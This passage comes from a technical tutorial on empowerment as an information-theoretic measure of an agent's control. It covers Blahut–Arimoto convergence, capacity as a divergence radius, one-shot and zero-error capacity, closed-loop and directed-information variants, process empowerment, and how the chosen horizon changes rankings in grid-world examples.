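For fixed action probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the best table, and the score then equals the mutual information. For a fixed table, the best action probabilities are proportional to $2^{\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\log_2\varphi(a\mid s')}$. In the example, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 2/3 if the agent is in room 1 and zero if it is in room 2. The best action probabilities for that table have the ratio $\frac23:\sqrt{\frac13}$, which is again 0.536 to 0.464. Each step of the algorithm improves the table and then the action probabilities.

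Neither improvement can lower the score, so the mutual information never falls, and it can't rise above the capacity. Ji and colleagues restate the standard result that mutual information is concave in the input distribution, meaning that a mixture of two distributions gives at least as much mutual information as the weighted average of what each gives separately. Any local maximum is therefore also the global maximum, so the mutual information can't settle at a lower value.

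*Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, 2024) reviews how fast the algorithm converges. With $m$ possible inputs, the error after $t$ steps is at most of order $\log(m)/t$. The error shrinks exponentially if there is a single best distribution and it uses every input. This is the case on the two-button panel, where each late step removes about three-fifths of the remaining error. The paper also proves that reaching a small error $\varepsilon$ takes at most of order $\log(\log(m)/\varepsilon)$ steps.

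The number of steps is therefore rarely the obstacle. But each step has to go through every combination of input and output, and the inputs are whole action sequences. A noisy version of the maze with 100 cells, five actions and a five-step horizon would have 312,500 combinations, and a sixth action step would multiply that by five. Each state is also a separate optimisation problem, because empowerment has no recursive formula relating a state's value to those of its neighbours. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contrasts this with value iteration, which computes the value of each state from the values of its neighbours.

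### Capacity as a radius

The divergences in the algorithm also give capacity a geometric meaning. Treat the outcome distribution of each action as a point and choose any distribution $q$ as a centre. The largest divergence from one of the points to $q$ is the radius of a ball that contains them all. Empowerment is the radius of the smallest such ball:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\min_q\max_a D\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q\big).$$

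The proof starts from an identity that holds for any input distribution and any centre:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q\big)=I(A;S_n)+D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is never negative, so the average divergence is at least the mutual information, and the largest divergence is at least the average. For the maximising distribution, the mutual information equals the capacity, so no ball can have a radius smaller than the capacity.

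The ball centred on $q$, the average outcome distribution under the maximising distribution over actions, has exactly that radius. If some action's outcome distribution had a divergence from $q$ greater than the capacity, the agent could raise the mutual information by taking that action slightly more often, which is impossible at a maximum. So every action's divergence from $q$ is at most the capacity. For actions with positive probability it equals the capacity, since their average divergence is the capacity and none exceeds it.

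On the two-button panel, the centre gives room 1 a probability of 0.8 and room 2 a probability of 0.2, and each button's outcome distribution has a divergence of 0.322 bits from it. On the four-button panel, the centre gives each room a probability of one quarter. The divergence from it is 2 bits for perfectly reliable buttons and 0.643 bits for buttons that work 70% of the time. Noise moves all four outcome distributions closer to their average, so a smaller ball can hold them.

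If the two-button panel had a third button that triggered A or B by a fair coin toss, that button would lead to room 2 a quarter of the time. Its outcome distribution would be only 0.011 bits from the centre, well inside the ball, so it would add nothing to the agent's empowerment, even though its distribution differs from those of the other two buttons.

Ji and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that follow reactive policies, called skills, and to future states observed at a random time. They show that every skill used at the maximum lies on the boundary of the ball and at a corner of the set of distributions the agent can produce. A random mixture of skills with different outcomes is never at a corner, so reaching the maximum never requires one.

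They use this result to explain why states with high empowerment tend to be central. In one of their simulated grids, a key at the top of a hallway gives the agent access to regions that are otherwise closed. An agent seeking high empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the grid. The middle is the best place only if the agent has the key, so centrality in this sense depends on the futures available from a state as well as its position on the map.

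The radius also shows when to stop the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. At every step, the current mutual information is a lower limit on the capacity, and the largest divergence is an upper limit. For the two-button panel:

| Step | Probability of A | Lower limit (bits) | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
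| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

A program can stop once the two are close enough. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm on their random panels until the error was guaranteed to be below about a hundred-millionth of a bit.

### What a fraction of a bit means for one action

An agent with 1 bit can choose between two outcomes, but a value of 0.643 bits is harder to interpret. Shannon's coding theorem gives the number a precise meaning only for an agent that uses the same channel many times. Capacity is the highest rate at which messages can pass through a noisy channel while the probability of error approaches zero as the messages get longer. *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) describes it as remarkable that the formula for this rate involves only a single use of the channel, although achieving the rate takes messages many symbols long.

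Suppose the agent on the 0.7 panel presses button 1 to signal "yes" and button 2 to signal "no" to an observer who sees which room it enters. With one press, the observer is wrong 20% of the time, if they guess whenever the agent enters room 3 or 4. If the agent presses the same button three times, returning to the hallway after each press, the observer can compare the visits to rooms 1 and 2, and the error falls to 8.6%. But the agent then sends only a third of a bit per press. The coding theorem guarantees that better patterns of presses can make the error as small as one likes while still carrying almost 0.643 bits per press.

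All this depends on the agent returning to the hallway and facing fresh noise each time. An agent that acts only once can't make up for a bad press with later ones. A longer horizon doesn't provide this repetition, because the agent continues from wherever it landed and the measure uses only the final state. An agent that can see where it has landed may be able to correct some of the noise, but that changes the channel.

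Ji and colleagues offer another interpretation that also relies on repeated attempts, in which the agent restarts from the same state until it reaches a particular outcome. On the 0.7 panel, pressing buttons at random takes four attempts on average to reach a given room. Always pressing that room's button takes 1.43 on average, while always pressing a different one takes 10. When the agent presses a button, it enters that button's room seven times in ten. Reaching that room by sticking with the button would take 1.43 attempts on average instead of 4, a saving of 1.485 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Three times in ten, the agent enters a different room, and reaching that one with the same button would take 10 attempts on average instead of 4, a loss of 1.322. The average saving is 0.643, the panel's capacity.

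### Choices without errors

For a single action, it matters whether the agent has any choices that noise cannot mix up. Shannon, in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), calls two inputs adjacent if some output could come from either. The outcome will always show which of two actions the agent took only if those actions are not adjacent.

Suppose each of four buttons leads to its own room or the next one with equal probability, and button 4 leads to room 4 or room 1. Each press leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, so the capacity is $2-1=1$ bit. Button 1 leads to room 1 or 2, and button 3 leads to room 3 or 4. The agent can't choose its exact room, but its 1 bit corresponds to a choice between these two pairs of rooms, which it can make without error with a single press.

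The 0.7 panel has no such pair. Every button can lead to every room, so all the buttons are adjacent and it is impossible to tell for certain from the room which one the agent pressed. Repeated presses don't help, because Shannon proved that when all inputs are adjacent, any code with more than one message has some probability of error, however long it is. The panel's zero-error capacity is therefore zero, even though its ordinary capacity is 0.643 bits.

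When actions are noisy, repeating them can give an agent more error-free choices per action than acting once. Suppose five rooms form a ring, and each of five buttons leads either to its own room or to the next. At most two of the buttons can be used without any risk of confusing one with the other. Using only two such buttons gives $2\times2=4$ reliable messages over two presses, but Shannon found a way to get five. If the buttons are numbered from 0 to 4, no two of the pairs 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43 can produce the same sequence of rooms. An agent that acts repeatedly therefore has at least $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, error-free choices per press, compared with two for an agent that acts once.

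*The single-serving channel capacity* relaxes the requirement of no errors, and defines capacity as the number of bits that a single use can carry if every message has an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Costa, Langberg and Barros (2010), in *One-Shot Capacity of Discrete Channels*, show how to find it exactly. For the panels, this means assigning each chosen button a set of rooms. The sets can't overlap, and each button must lead to a room in its set with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of buttons that can have such sets.

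The table applies this to the two four-button panels.

| Error the agent can tolerate | Choices on the 0.7 panel | Choices on the own-or-next panel |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 to just below 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 to just below 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | 4 | 4 |

The effective number of futures on the 0.7 panel, 1.56, doesn't match any of these. Capacity is higher on the own-or-next panel, at 1 bit against 0.643. That is the right order for an agent that must avoid mistakes, but an agent that can tolerate missing 30% of the time has more choices on the 0.7 panel.

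When errors are rare, capacity is closer to the lenient standard than to the strict one. Costa and colleagues give an example with three inputs, which we can picture as buttons. The first button always leads to its own room, and the other two lead there by mistake 1% and 2% of the time. Because all three can lead to the same room, the agent has no error-free choice under the strict standard. Under the lenient standard, with a tolerance of 2%, it has all three choices, or 1.58 bits. The capacity is about 1.51 bits.

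Bits do set a limit on what an agent can achieve with one action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates the probability of a wrong guess to the information available. Suppose someone gives the agent one of $N$ rooms as a target, all equally likely, and it misses with average probability $e$. Its channel must then have a capacity of at least

$$\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)\text{ bits}.$$

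For four rooms and a miss rate of 0.3, this is 0.643 bits. So no agent with 0.643 bits can hit its target more than 70% of the time, and the agent in the 0.7 panel reaches this limit. With 1 bit, the limit is about 81%, but the agent in the own-or-next panel hits its target only 50% of the time. Capacity limits how often an agent can succeed in a single attempt, but the agent may fall well short of that limit.

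A designer who cares about single actions could therefore use the one-shot measure, but it is much harder to compute. Costa and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard for error tolerances below one third, so no known method is fast for every large channel.

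## Does it matter if the agent can react along the way?

The $n$-step definition assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. When outcomes are random, an agent that can observe each outcome before choosing its next action may have far more control than this definition measures.

Suppose an agent has a switch. In the first step, wind knocks the switch to on or off with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can flip the switch or leave it alone. If the agent has to decide in advance whether to flip, the switch ends up on half the time either way, so the agent's two-step empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can look first, it can follow the policy "make sure the switch is on" or the policy "make sure the switch is off". Both always work, so the agent can choose between two outcomes, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

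Engineers call a plan open loop if it is fixed in advance and closed loop if it responds to events. In a route-planning example from *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), an obstacle blocks either the left or right passage on a short route. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and since either plan may fail, it may prefer a longer, safer route. A closed-loop planner can also score "enter, then take whichever passage is open".

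The fixed action sequences are used only to score a state. An agent that seeks high open-loop empowerment still observes its surroundings and recalculates after every real step, but it may underestimate what it could do from its current state.

Researchers mostly used the open-loop form because treating each sequence as a single action makes the calculation much simpler, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. There are far more policies than sequences. An agent with five actions has 25 two-step sequences. If noise could leave it in any of five cells after the first step, a policy would have to specify a second action for each of those cells, so there would be $5\times5^5=15{,}625$ policies.

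### When looking adds nothing

If nothing is random, an agent that knows its starting state and the effects of its actions can predict every later state, so observing those states tells it nothing new. Any deterministic policy then produces one sequence of actions, which the agent could have chosen in advance. Policies therefore lead to the same final states as fixed sequences do, and control over the endpoint is the logarithm of the number of those states in either case. The values for the maze and the open grid would be the same if the agent could react.

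### Choosing among whole policies

The most direct way to include feedback is to treat a whole policy as a single input, just as the original definition does with a whole sequence. If $\Pi$ is the policy the agent picks, its closed-loop empowerment is

$$\max_{p(\pi)} I(\Pi;\,S_n\mid S_0=s).$$

For the switch, there are four policies to consider: always flip, never flip, make sure it's on, and make sure it's off. Always flipping and never flipping both leave the switch on half the time. The maximising distribution gives those two zero probability and the other two equal probability, so the empowerment is 1 bit.

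*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) used this form and called the policies "options". Ji and colleagues call them skills. They label each one and show that drawing the labels uniformly loses nothing, because an agent that should use one behaviour more often can give it more labels.

Gregor and colleagues built a grid world where feedback makes a large difference. A corridor leads into an open square whose cells are coloured like a chessboard. On one colour the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a corner at the end of the corridor, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

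An agent that can see its cell's colour always knows which actions are safe, but a blind agent soon loses track of it. If safe moves failed half the time, for example, every action a blind agent took after the first would have an even chance of being unsafe, so a six-step sequence would have a chance of at most 1 in 32 of avoiding the trap.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of each cell for action sequences of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor near the trap. With closed-loop policies, the number of cells the agent can reliably reach grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, and empowerment is highest in the middle of the square.

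They also trained agents in ordinary grids where a random push followed every step. The table gives the effective number of futures.

| World | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest world, the agent's empowerment was 2.2 bits without feedback and 5.5 bits with it. An agent trained in the same world without the pushes had about 403 futures, or 8.7 bits, so feedback recovered only part of the empowerment lost to the pushes. These are estimates from trained networks, and the exact capacities may be higher.

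### Directed information

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also want a closed-loop measure, because the person whose power they study watches the world while acting. But they measure information between actions and the whole trajectory, and with feedback, ordinary mutual information can be high just because the person's actions respond to what they see, even if those actions don't affect the world.

For example, if the switch is disconnected, it behaves like a coin that lands at random and then stays put. The agent looks at the coin and presses the matching button, "heads" or "tails". The mutual information between its actions and the coin is 1 bit, although it had no influence on the coin. As with the panel of lit buttons, cutting the link from the agent's sensors to its actions would reveal this lack of influence, but it would also remove the feedback.

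James Massey, an information theorist, introduced a quantity in 1990 that avoids this. Directed information asks, at each step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already reveal:

$$I(A\to S\mid s)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1},\,S_0=s).$$

For the coin, both terms are zero. The agent's first action comes before the coin lands and carries no information about how it will land. By the time the agent presses the button, the previous state already shows the result. For the working switch, the first term is also zero, but the second can reach 1 bit, because you can't tell from the switch's earlier position whether the agent will flip it.

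In the coin example, the agent copies the coin, so the whole missing bit flows from its observations to its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law by which the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed information in each direction. If the agent doesn't react to what it sees, the directed information from observations to actions is zero, so the directed information from actions to observations equals the mutual information.

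Abel and colleagues call an agent's capacity to be influenced by its observations plasticity. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse's plasticity is highest at one end of the row, where the light changes at random and the lever does nothing. Its empowerment is highest at the other end, where the lever controls the light completely.

Capdepuy proposed using directed information for closed-loop empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it as the maximum of $I(A\to S\mid s)$ over all policies in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. They point out that this value is never lower than the open-loop value, because action sequences are a special case of policies and the endpoint is part of the trajectory. It is also never lower than the capacity over policies for the same horizon. They prove that a trajectory can't reveal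 more about a person's goal than the directed information allows. The proof works for any hidden label that influences the world only through actions, including a skill label.

However, besides allowing feedback, this definition also measures control over the whole trajectory. In the switch example, an agent that decides in advance by tossing a coin also gets 1 bit of directed information, because anyone who sees the switch before and after the second step can tell whether the agent flipped it. The agent controls whether the switch changes, but not its final position.

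Endpoint and trajectory measures still differ when nothing is random. Directed information then gives the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On the open grid, an agent has 25 different two-step trajectories (4.64 bits) but only 13 possible endpoints (3.70 bits). An agent that can toggle a lamp at each of five steps has 1 bit of control over whether the lamp is on at the end, but it can produce 32 trajectories, which is 5 bits.

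If the agent can't react, the directed measure over the full period reduces to the mutual information between the actions and the whole sequence of observations. Abel and colleagues state that it reduces to the original definition of empowerment, but the lamp is also a counterexample to that claim, because the directed measure is 5 bits and the original definition gives 1.

Measuring the trajectory has a practical advantage. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the maximum over $n$ steps, $D_n(s)$, has the recursive formula that endpoint empowerment lacks:

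$$D_n(s)=\max_{p(a)}\Big[I(A_1;S_1\mid S_0=s)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,D_{n-1}(s')\Big],$$

where $p(s'\mid s)$ averages over the agent's choice of action and $D_0$ is zero. A program can start from the last step and work backwards, as in value iteration, without ever listing sequences or policies.

### Process empowerment and the coin

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep the endpoint as the output but enlarge the input. It includes the states that the agent observes along the way as well as its actions:

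$$\max I(S_1,\dots,S_{n-1},A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid S_0=s).$$

The maximum is again over policies that can react to everything that has happened so far. For the working switch, the value is 1 bit, because the switch's first position and the agent's action together determine its final position. But the value for the coin is also 1 bit, because the final state is heads or tails with equal probability and the earlier state reveals which, whatever the agent does.

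| Measure | Working switch (bits) | Coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop, endpoint | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity over policies, endpoint | 1 | 0 |
| Directed information, trajectory | 1 | 0 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 1 |

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of both the actions and the observed states, and therefore of noise. They keep this form because they can compute it with a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between inferring the likely history from the final state and improving the policy for each step. They suggest a "more puristic" version that would still let actions depend on the observed states but would average those states out of the information term. They leave open whether an equally convenient algorithm exists for it.

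Taken literally, this repair would not be enough. Averaging out the observed states leaves the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the final state, which an agent can still raise to 1 bit by copying the coin. Capacity over policies passes both tests and keeps the final state as the output, but it has an enormous number of possible inputs. Directed information also passes both tests, and a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for it has existed since 2013, but its natural output is the whole trajectory.

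The coin example reflects a general pattern. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, earlier states and actions add no information about the final state once the second-to-last state is known. Process empowerment therefore subtracts only the noise in the final step, and noise from earlier steps can add to the value. Suppose that on an open grid, wind pushes the agent to one of the four adjacent cells at random on each move, whatever action it takes. After two moves, the agent's position has 3 bits of entropy, of which 2 bits remain once its position after the first move is known. Its two-step process empowerment is therefore 1 bit, even though it has no control over where it goes.

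### The Windy Bridge

Tiomkin and colleagues compare process and open-loop empowerment in a small grid world called the Windy Bridge. A narrow corridor on the left leads to a three-step bridge, with open space beyond it. The cells beside the bridge are water, and an agent that falls in can no longer affect anything. The agent can move in four directions. With probability $1-\alpha$ it moves as intended, and with probability $\alpha$ the wind moves it to a random adjacent cell. The random cell is sometimes the intended one, so when $\alpha=0.3$ the agent makes its intended move 77.5% of the time.

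Open-loop empowerment is moderately high in the corridor, falls towards the middle of the bridge and rises again on the far side. It dips because a fixed sequence of actions can't allow for the wind. For example, a plan to cross the bridge and then turn left puts the agent in the water if the wind has held it back by one step. From the corridor or the first half of the bridge, so many sequences go wrong that the open space on the far side doesn't raise the value. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the left, even though it would have many more options on the right.

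Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge because the imagined agent can correct its course. Averaged over all states, it is 2.49 nats at $\alpha=0.3$, which is 3.59 bits, or about 12 effective futures. The open-loop average at the same noise level is lower, but the paper shows it only on a graph. The two averages are identical when $\alpha=0$, and as noise increases, both fall and the gap between them widens.

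The gap doesn't measure how much control the agent gains from feedback. Process empowerment includes noise that open-loop empowerment subtracts, so a gap could appear even if reacting were useless. The dip on the bridge is stronger evidence against the open-loop measure, because the dip leads the agent to avoid a crossing it could often make by reacting to where the wind takes it.

Two further experiments test whether the values are useful for steering. In both, the agent has a position and a velocity, and its actions can change only the velocity. Some of its moves come from a ready-made controller and the rest from empowerment.

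In the Hallway experiment, the controller always pushes the agent to the right, regardless of a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. Without noise or empowerment, the agent gets stuck a third of the time. Both open-loop and process empowerment guide it around the obstacle when there is no noise, but once the probability of a random move reaches 0.2, only process empowerment still works. In the Race experiment, the controller drives the agent around a circular track but pushes it off at certain points. With a noise probability of 0.25, open-loop empowerment almost completely fails to keep the agent on the track, while process empowerment still gives considerable protection.

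Tiomkin and colleagues suggest that open-loop empowerment worked well in earlier studies because those worlds were "forgiving", meaning that more noise caused only a gradual loss of control. The Hallway and Race results support using feedback in less forgiving worlds. But process empowerment was compared only with the open-loop form, so the results don't show whether process empowerment guides an agent better than directed information or capacity over policies would.

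## How does the horizon change the value?

The definition of empowerment doesn't specify how many steps ahead to look, so someone has to choose, whether or not the agent can react along the way. That choice can change which of two places scores higher.

### How fast the value grows

On the open grid, the agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, which gives 61 cells after five steps and 221 after ten. Doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the number of reachable cells, which adds about 2 bits, so empowerment grows like $2\log_2 n$. In a corridor one cell wide, the agent can reach only $2n+1$ cells, so doubling the horizon adds about 1 bit.

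Empowerment grows much faster in a branching tree. Suppose the agent takes one of two branches at every step and no two routes ever meet. The number of places it can reach doubles with each step, so each step adds 1 bit.

| Steps | Corridor (bits) | Open grid (bits) | Branching tree (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.93 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 7.79 | 10 |
| 20 | 5.36 | 9.72 | 20 |

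The grid has more reachable places than the tree for the first six steps, but the tree has more from the seventh step on, when it has 128 and the grid has 113. In general, growth is slow when different routes lead to the same states, as they do for an agent that only moves around, and fast when each choice has a lasting effect. In a finite world, growth stops at the limit set by the number of states.

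A longer horizon never lowers the value if the agent can wait and waiting leaves the whole state unchanged, because the agent can carry out any shorter plan and then wait. Without that option, the value can rise and fall as the horizon grows. Suppose each room behind the four-button panel has a single door leading back to the hallway, and the agent has to move at every step. From the hallway, its empowerment is 2 bits over an odd number of steps, because it can end in any of the four rooms, and 0 over an even number, because it always ends in the hallway. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this kind, where the value depends on whether the horizon $n$ is even, so it has no limit as $n$ grows.

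### Two places that swap order

One agent is in the centre of a sealed room of 3 by 3 cells, and another is at the dead end of a corridor. The corridor is four cells long, counting the dead end, and opens into the middle of one side of a large hall. Both agents can move in four directions or wait.

The agent in the room can reach 5 cells in one step and all 9 in two, so a longer horizon adds no more. The agent in the corridor gains one cell per step until it gets to the hall, where each further step adds more cells than the one before. In $n$ steps, for $n \geq 4$, it can reach $4+(n-3)^2$ cells.

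| Steps | Sealed room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 2 cells, 1 bit |
| 2 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 8 cells, 3 bits |
| 6 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| 10 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 53 cells, 5.73 bits |

The room has the higher value for horizons of up to five steps, and the corridor from six steps on. Both rankings are correct. If something will happen within five steps, the agent in the room can reach more places by then. A longer corridor would delay the reversal, but not beyond nine steps, because the agent could then reach ten cells in the corridor alone.

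Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent cares about the distant future. The example partly supports them, because the claim that one place has more empowerment than another is incomplete without a stated horizon.

### Looking too close or too far

With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on the adjacent cells. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a locked room can then have the same empowerment as one in an open field. For example, an agent in the centre of the 3 by 3 room can reach 5 cells in one step, as it could on an infinite grid. A one-step map of the 10 by 10 maze has at most five different values, because the agent has only five actions.

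A longer horizon moves this blind spot further away but doesn't remove it. On the grid with the pushable box, an agent more than five steps from the box has a five-step value of 5.93 bits, the same as if there were no box.

Short horizons are still often useful, because many worlds look much the same throughout. Klyubin and colleagues found that maze cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells, so a short look ahead gave the agent some information about the whole maze. According to Salge and colleagues, later work found a similar relationship in the box world and in random networks, but in the box world it did not hold when the box was beyond the horizon. They consider it an open question when local empowerment reflects a world's overall layout.

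The number of steps also depends on how finely a designer divides time. Jung and colleagues note that one-step empowerment is usually not meaningful in practice, and that small simulation steps make the required $n$ large. With a step size of 0.01, for instance, one unit of simulated time takes 100 actions.

A long horizon raises the empowerment of every cell in a connected world to the state ceiling, which is the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" again. With 100 steps, every cell in the maze has the same value, 6.64 bits.

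In a closed corridor of nine cells, the gap in empowerment between the middle cell and an end cell first grows and then shrinks as the horizon lengthens. An agent that can wait can reach 3 cells within one step from the middle and 2 from an end, a gap of 0.58 bits. Within four steps it can reach all 9 cells from the middle and 5 from an end, which widens the gap to 0.85 bits. The gap falls to 0.36 bits at six steps and to zero at eight. The best horizon for telling these cells apart is therefore about half the corridor's length, so a designer needs to know something about the corridor to choose it.

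Even at long horizons, places that the agent can't travel between can still have different values. However long the horizon gets, the sealed room stays at 3.17 bits and a state that represents death stays at 0, while the connected maze settles at 6.64. At a very long horizon, the value therefore depends on whether the agent has gone through a one-way door, but not on where it is within a region.

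Noise can also make empowerment nearly the same in every cell, by erasing the effects of where the agent started. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 10% chance of being moved to a random cell. After 50 steps, the chance that this has never happened is about 0.5%, so the starting cell makes almost no difference to the agent's 50-step empowerment. The shared value is lower than the logarithm of the number of cells, because the agent can't reliably choose the cell where it ends up.

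### Options that merge before the end

Because the measure depends only on the final state, it can leave out choices that matter on the way there. Suppose the four rooms behind the panel each have one exit, and all four exits lead to the same courtyard, where the agent stays. The one-step value is 2 bits, but the value for two or more steps is 0. A second agent that walks to the courtyard through a single passage also scores 0, although it never had a choice. If one of the four rooms contained food, only the first agent could decide to pass through that room.

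Looking at several horizons would reveal the choice in this funnel, but some differences between environments don't show up at any horizon. Suppose an agent first enters a left or right room and then a left or right garden, where it stays. In one version, each room leads only to the garden on its own side. In the other, the agent can enter either garden from either room. Both versions give 1 bit at every horizon. But if there is one reward in the left room and another in the right garden, the agent can collect both only in the second version.

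Turner and colleagues use a pair of states with this property to argue that empowerment doesn't properly capture how present actions affect future choice. They suggest that measuring the channel from actions to trajectories might fix this. It does here, because the agent has two possible trajectories (1 bit) if the gardens are tied to the rooms and four (2 bits) if they are not.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure trajectories in bits for the whole period, not bits per step, so the value can keep growing with the horizon even after the agent can reach every state. Differences between places can also last. In a closed corridor of three cells, every cell has the same endpoint empowerment at horizons of two or more steps. But the number of distinct trajectories remains about 1.41 times as large from the middle cell as from an end cell, a difference of half a bit. From either cell, the trajectory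 value rises by about 1.27 bits per step, mostly because the agent can pace back and forth in more ways.

### Adding up the horizons

One way to avoid picking a single horizon is to use many and add the results. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define discounted empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

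The one-step value has a weight of 1, the two-step value a weight of $\lambda$, and so on, where the discount factor $\lambda$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. An episode is one run of the task, and $H$ is its length. Raising 2 to the power of the resulting score no longer gives an effective number of futures.

Summing empowerment over horizons can still distinguish states that are equal at the longest horizon. Once a horizon is long enough to make every state equal, it adds the same amount to every score, so the differences between scores don't change. In the nine-cell corridor with $\lambda=1$, the middle cell scores 4.1 bits higher than an end cell. This gap comes entirely from the first seven horizons, so raising $H$ further doesn't change it. With $\lambda=0.95$, the gap is 3.6 bits.

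Schneider and colleagues tested the idea on agents learning to navigate a grid world. They first trained each agent without a task, rewarding it for being in states with high empowerment. They then rewarded it for reaching a particular goal cell instead, and measured how quickly it learned. In this grid world, 32-step empowerment was almost the same everywhere.

They compared horizons using REINFORCE, a simple learning method that makes actions more likely if they came before high rewards. Pre-training helped less when the horizon was too short or too long. Performance depended heavily on $n$ but very little on $\lambda$, so they used $\lambda = 0.95$ and $H=32$ in their later tests of discounted empowerment. The discounted version did well without tuning the horizon. In the corridor, changing $\lambda$ mostly rescales a gap that comes from the same few horizons, which may explain why $\lambda$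 had so little effect.

Pre-training helped agents most when they learned with REINFORCE or a basic actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future reward. The gains were small for two more advanced methods, and one of these, PPO, showed no clear improvement. Schneider and colleagues suspect that pre-training helps by making learning steadier, and so helps less when the method already has ways of doing this.

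They also tested plain five-step empowerment in a noisy world where the agent slipped sideways. Pre-trained agents again learned faster than agents trained from scratch. The experiment supports using empowerment in noisy worlds, but it doesn't show that adding up horizons works better than choosing one.

The claim that discounted empowerment removes the need to pick a horizon is also too strong. In the comparison between the sealed room and the corridor, the corridor scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.8, assuming a long episode and a hall that never fills up. The results were insensitive to $\lambda$, but they came from a world with a fairly regular layout. Where a few poor steps lead to something much better, choosing $\lambda$ means deciding how far ahead to look, just as choosing $n$ did.

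### Stopping at a random time

Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a random one. The agent picks a skill and follows it until the run stops, and the channel's output is the state at that moment. The run stops after exactly $t$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. On average, the agent takes one step if $\gamma=0.5$ and 19 steps if $\gamma=0.95$.

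The run stops before the agent moves with probability $1-\gamma$. For an agent that can go to any of $K$ places in one step and then stay there, the value is therefore $\gamma\log_2 K$. On the four-button panel, if the agent stays in the room it chose, this is 1 bit for $\gamma=0.5$ and 1.9 bits for $\gamma=0.95$.

Ji and colleagues computed the measure in 8 by 8 grids with interior walls and a door. In one grid, the door was in the centre and had high empowerment even with $\gamma=0.5$. In another, the high values at $\gamma=0.5$ were in the middle of each side of the room, where the agent had many nearby cells to choose from. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.95 moved the high values to the door. Going left or right from there makes a large difference to how soon the agent reaches either side, but that difference takes several steps to appear.

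The door experiments therefore show the same kind of reversal as the sealed room and the corridor, with $\gamma$ in place of $n$. A random stopping time avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone still has to choose the typical time scale. The map also becomes flat as $\gamma$ approaches 1 in a connected, deterministic world where the agent can wait, because the agent can almost always reach its chosen destination before the run stops, wherever it started.

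### Why the two remedies disagree

Both remedies give distant horizons less weight, but they may produce different rankings because they differ in what the observer knows and in how many plans the agent may use. When Schneider and colleagues add up horizons, each term assumes a known number of steps and uses the best distribution over actions for that number. With a random stopping time, the agent must use a single set of skills for every possible duration, and the observer can't always tell from the final state how long the run lasted.

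Let $Z$ be the agent's skill, $T$ the stopping time and $C_t$ the largest amount of information that any set of skills can carry into the state after exactly $t$ steps. Then

$$I(Z;S_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\,I(Z;S_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\,C_t.$$

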